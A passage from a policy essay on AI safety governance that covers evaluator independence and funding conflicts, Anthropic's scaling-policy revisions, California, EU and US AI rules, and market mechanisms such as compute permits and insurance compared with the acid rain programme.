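Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a more careful criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the twelve member organizations of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had called for independent evaluators inside the companies. Many of the members' staff had worked for a developer, for a charity with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money), or for another group that such charities fund. The head of one member, Guidelight, had previously worked for OpenAI and for a charity that funds AI safety.

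Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell shareholders funded a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", and the charity funded the companies' inspectors. He expects the groups to reply that the donors have moved their shares into charitable funds, or that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that independence also depends on how the arrangement looks to the public. In its own policy, METR tells staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all about a conflict of interest would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

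By that standard, he has a good case for more disclosure, but he hasn't shown that the links changed anyone's findings. His own example suggests otherwise, since Adler, who made the remark about Anthropic getting everyone killed, co-founded Guidelight. However, Adler used to work for OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, so his criticism would be stronger evidence of independence if he had aimed it at OpenAI.

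No public register lists where AI safety researchers work or who pays them, so most of the evidence about their careers comes from individual moves. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he said he had shown his announcement to both organizations' press staff before publishing it. Such moves bring knowledge of the risks into the company, but they also give researchers who stay behind a reason to avoid upsetting a possible future employer.

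Anthropic's flotation could make the question of money far more pressing. About half its staff have joined a programme under which the company adds up to three shares for every one they give to charity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company will add roughly $53 billion, at $95 a share. The seven founders have also said they will give away 80% of their shares, but the company's prospectus describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable.

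Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Even 1% of what the staff and the company have promised would be about $760 million, more than ten times the $71 million that METR raised in half a year. Groups that accepted the money could offer higher salaries than groups that refused it. METR would then give up much more by keeping its policy than it does today, and a young researcher who wanted to avoid the company's money might have few places to work.

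The donors would be paying for judgements about their own employer, usually while they still owned its shares, even if they didn't want to protect the company. Many joined because they were worried about AI, and some might enjoy funding its critics. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until the spring of 2027, so safety groups have a few months to decide whether to accept their donations and on what terms.

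### Do groups with access criticise their hosts?

METR criticised Anthropic's risk reports in May and November 2026 and has not lost access so far. Three months after the first criticism, Anthropic let METR begin its most detailed study yet. The second criticism came two weeks before Anthropic's flotation, when the company had most reason to want good news. Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 and was testing Anthropic's models again the following year.

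This record counts against the simplest version of the co-optation charge. It also counts against Alexander's fear that safety groups would lose their access if they voiced criticism, at least when the criticism is specific and comes with evidence. An endorsement from a respected environmental group sometimes protects a company from protests, but the evaluators have not protected Anthropic from other critics. Safety advocates made their largest public attack on Anthropic in the same autumn that the company gave METR desks in its offices.

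But METR and Apollo criticised particular reports and models, and did not use their access to argue that the company should stop building more powerful ones. METR has also admitted dropping some weak but unflattering claims, and outsiders can't tell how many other criticisms an evaluator decided weren't worth the trouble of raising.

Most people who have condemned a company's whole direction did so after giving up their access. Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities as he resigned, and Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth so that he would remain free to criticise the company. Coxon left Anthropic about ten weeks before its shares began trading.

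## Whether access to AI developers has led to binding rules

The acid rain law limited emissions in tons and fined companies that emitted more than their allowances covered. No American law sets a comparable limit on how dangerous an AI model may be. The nearest equivalent is SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. Developers had been writing such policies voluntarily since 2023, with some help from safety groups, so access contributed to the law. But the companies still decide most of what the policies require.

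### From voluntary promises to law

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts. They gave up little, because they decided how much testing was enough and nobody could fine them for breaking the promise. METR's trials with GPT-4 and Claude that spring were among the few examples of what outside testing for dangerous abilities might involve. In October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

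Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, after taking advice from METR. The policy required Anthropic to add stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that lawmakers would draw on it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

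California's legislature tried to make such policies compulsory in 2024. SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut them down. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm was one of the bill's official sponsors.

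OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic, the developer closest to the safety movement, asked for changes, above all that the state be able to seek penalties only if a disaster had happened or was imminent. Wiener accepted many of the changes, which weakened the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

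Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistle-blowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI did not endorse it, and had asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Encode, an advocacy group founded by students, was among the sponsors. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

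The evaluators with access to developers helped show what a safety policy could contain, but the groups that campaigned for the California bills worked mostly from outside. EDF did both jobs in 1989, and it refused to support a bill without a cap. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to do what most of them had already promised. That is useful against a developer that would rather publish nothing. But a $1 million fine is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, while the sulphur fine was about ten times the usual price of an allowance.

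The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is stricter. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to do so. During negotiations over the Act, OpenAI lobbied against classing general-purpose models as high-risk, and the Future of Life Institute campaigned for rules to cover them.

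A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act. Even under the code, developers propose their own thresholds for unacceptable risk, though European officials can challenge them.

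### A promise that its author can change

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which said the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped this commitment.

Anthropic explained that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials end. It also said that the government had turned against regulation, and that one company couldn't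 achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger an expensive pause.

The promise had also been less firm than many people thought. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The 2024 version extended this exception to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But a commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did.

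Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They later decided that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep, and pointed out that Anthropic had not removed any existing safeguard. That is a fair defence of the new policy, but it also shows how little the old promise was worth, since Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain while competing and dropped the commitment that might have lost it its lead.

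Holden Karnofsky, who had once joined OpenAI's board to press for safety, led the rewrite at Anthropic. The main argument for the change was that a careful company would only fall behind if it stopped alone. Critics of insiders could say that Karnofsky had taken on his employer's priorities, but Scott Alexander made a similar argument from outside the industry in 2022.

Smaller amendments attract less attention. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard, it changed a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called this a minor revision in its public log of changes. Other amendments strengthened the policy. In April 2026, a trust that oversees Anthropic gained the power to request outside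 reviews of the company's risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the ninth version in less than three years.

SB 53 allows a company to amend its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The acid rain law had the opposite fault, since the EPA couldn't tighten the cap even when the evidence justified it. An AI law will need revising more often than the acid rain law did, but developers shouldn't make the revisions. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties, so California may not be able to fine it for departing from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

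### The American and European rules in late 2026

Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. In October, an analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

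No evaluator has ever had that much power over a release. But the withdrawal is a poor model for regulation, because the government had published no measurable limit that Anthropic could have checked its models against. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Safety groups can't check whether the government is treating developers consistently or testing for the right dangers, whereas EDF could read the sulphur rules and check the emissions data.

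On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #83*) describe its contents as voluntary commitments, much like those of 2023. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

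Congress has considered firmer rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Giving up SB 53 for a real power to block models could be worthwhile, but only if the federal law specifies when the government must use that power.

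Amodei (2026) set out his own proposals on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the pace of the most advanced development. Access has most clearly influenced the proposal for embedded evaluators. METR worked inside Anthropic that autumn, the White House accord recommended a similar arrangement, and Amodei now wants Congress to make it compulsory.

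The proposed speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to develop better ones. Anthropic has adopted a trial wait of 14 days, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026, *AI*). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and its work on alignment, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

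Anthropic still slows down sometimes, even without its old promise. It would also gain if a law made its rivals wait as long as it did, just as FedEx stood to gain from rules on cleaner trucks. That is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose the law's numbers, but not a reason to reject the law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, but calls Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

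An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and its original timetable allowed the European Commission to begin fining them in August 2026.

### Why sulphur was easier

The danger of an AI model has no unit of measurement comparable to the tons of sulphur dioxide that a smokestack monitor can count. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* similarly contrasts AI risk with global warming, which scientists can measure objectively. It adds that nobody knows at what level of ability a model could escape human control, so any numerical limit would be somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds supports this, since the company had full access to the models and still couldn't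 tell whether they had crossed those thresholds.

Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model but, as Leicht warned, a limit on it goes out of date. If a dangerous ability takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to produce today and better methods halve that number every year, then three years from now a developer could produce it with 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, an eighth of a limit set at today's number. A ton of sulphur dioxide, by contrast, does about as much damage in the same place now as it did in 1990.

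Sulphur regulators could also wait until the end of the year to penalize excess emissions. A power company that emitted too much paid a fine and gave up allowances from the next year's supply, so lower emissions later made up for the excess. That works because most of the harm comes from total emissions over many months. If someone steals a dangerous model or uses it to start an epidemic, its developer can't make up for it by training a smaller model the next year. An AI rule therefore has to stop the developer before the harm occurs, when the evidence for it is weakest.

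### Permits, private regulators and insurance

Some researchers want to use markets to control AI, much as Congress used them to control sulphur emissions. The main proposals are tradable permits for computing power, private regulators that compete for business, and compulsory insurance.

| | What the rule limits | Who measures it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain programme | Tons of sulphur dioxide | Smokestack monitors, checked by the EPA | $2,000 a ton, plus allowances from the next year |
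| Computing permits | Total computing power | Chip registries and data centre inspectors | Fines or loss of chips |
| Private regulators | Risks the government chooses | Licensed firms, supervised by the government | Sanctions on the developer; a failing regulator loses its licence |
| Compulsory insurance | Nothing directly | Insurers | Higher premiums, or a ban on operating without cover |

Computing permits most closely resemble the sulphur market. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries would cap their total production of robots and computing hardware. Companies would bid for permits to build them and could trade the permits freely. The state would pay the proceeds to its citizens, whereas Congress gave away most of the sulphur allowances. Evasion would be harder than under a tax on existing machines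 because companies would need a permit before building.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists ways to measure and enforce a cap on computing power. Cloud companies could report large training runs, an international registry could track AI chips, and physical limits on the connections between chips could stop anyone from combining too many. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so regulators would have far fewer suppliers to watch than there were power plants in the US acid rain programme.

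Trading permits is a problem because it can concentrate computing power. Suppose ten companies each hold permits for 10 units of computing power. If one buys all the others' permits, it can use 100 units to train a single model. The total is still 100, but that model may be much more dangerous than any of the ten the companies would have trained separately. Sulphur trading only shifted some of the harm, but with AI the concentration of computing power may be the main danger. Permits could still slow the whole industry, but each training run would also need its own limit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market for efficiency, accessibility and sustainability, which are easier to reconcile with trading.

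Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market in regulation. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private firms to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms, which would compete by finding cheaper or better ways to check AI systems. This might help where public agencies lack experts. But developers would choose and pay their own regulator, so they would have a reason to pick a lenient one. EDF refused its partners' money to avoid that incentive. The government would have to catch lenient regulators and revoke their licences, and for that it would again need a way to measure the danger.

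Such a scheme suits self-driving cars better than frontier models, because cars have enough accidents for regulators to compare. A regulator that allowed frontier models a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year would probably see no catastrophe for decades.

Compulsory insurance would put a price on risk without the government having to choose a limit. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed it together with stricter liability for AI companies. An insurer would have its own money at stake and could charge a careless developer more. But an insurer can cover only part of a very large loss. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the insurer will pay at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $10 million, so the developer's premium would be roughly 1% of the expected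 damage.

Insurance is more promising for moderate harms, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. Insurers can learn from such incidents and demand better security. Amodei argues that companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with every AI law, and that liability alone isn't enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

### Keeping AI safety out of party politics

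A market for AI would require Congress to pass a law. Climate laws became much harder to pass once the parties split over the environment. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts studied how environmentalism became partisan, partly to help keep AI safety from becoming partisan too.

He blames particular choices more than broad social changes. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his work, climate scientists and environmentalists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s while neglecting Republicans still willing to listen. Their allies proposed an energy tax with exemptions for favoured industries in 1993, and the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty whose terms the Senate had already rejected, followed in 1997. These defeats helped fossil fuel companies win Republicans over.

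*A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* found critical flaws in the report, and the reviewer would have rejected it for an academic conference. Schmalensee and Stavins emphasize safe districts and primary elections, and attribute less of the outcome to activists. EDF's record is also hard to reconcile with Heninger's argument, because the group had worked closely with a Republican White House and spent years recruiting companies that Republicans respected. But EDF was only one group in a movement that mostly sided with Democrats, and Heninger warns against relying too heavily on a single case.

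AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* recommends making allies in both parties and continuing to seek them after one party turns hostile. It also recommends that AI safety groups attract many kinds of people and avoid public positions on unrelated issues. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends a broader campaign that treats everything from misinformation and job losses to extinction as one problem. That could attract more supporters, but it could also involve the campaign in more of the disputes that already divide the parties.

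Heninger warns that losing a fight over a flawed bill can do lasting damage. SB 1047 is a partial counterexample, since California passed a weaker law a year after the veto. In Washington, neither party had taken a fixed side by late 2026. The House draft had a sponsor from each party, and a Republican administration made Anthropic withdraw its models. But Basu described Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", so groups that work closely with Anthropic could lose Republican allies.

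His advice to work on local issues is the hardest to apply to AI, because a dangerous model threatens people everywhere. The closest substitute for local work is work in state legislatures. Alliances that would be difficult in Congress can form there, and California and New York have already passed laws. If Congress overrides those laws without passing strong rules of its own, safety groups will lose the place where they have had the most success.
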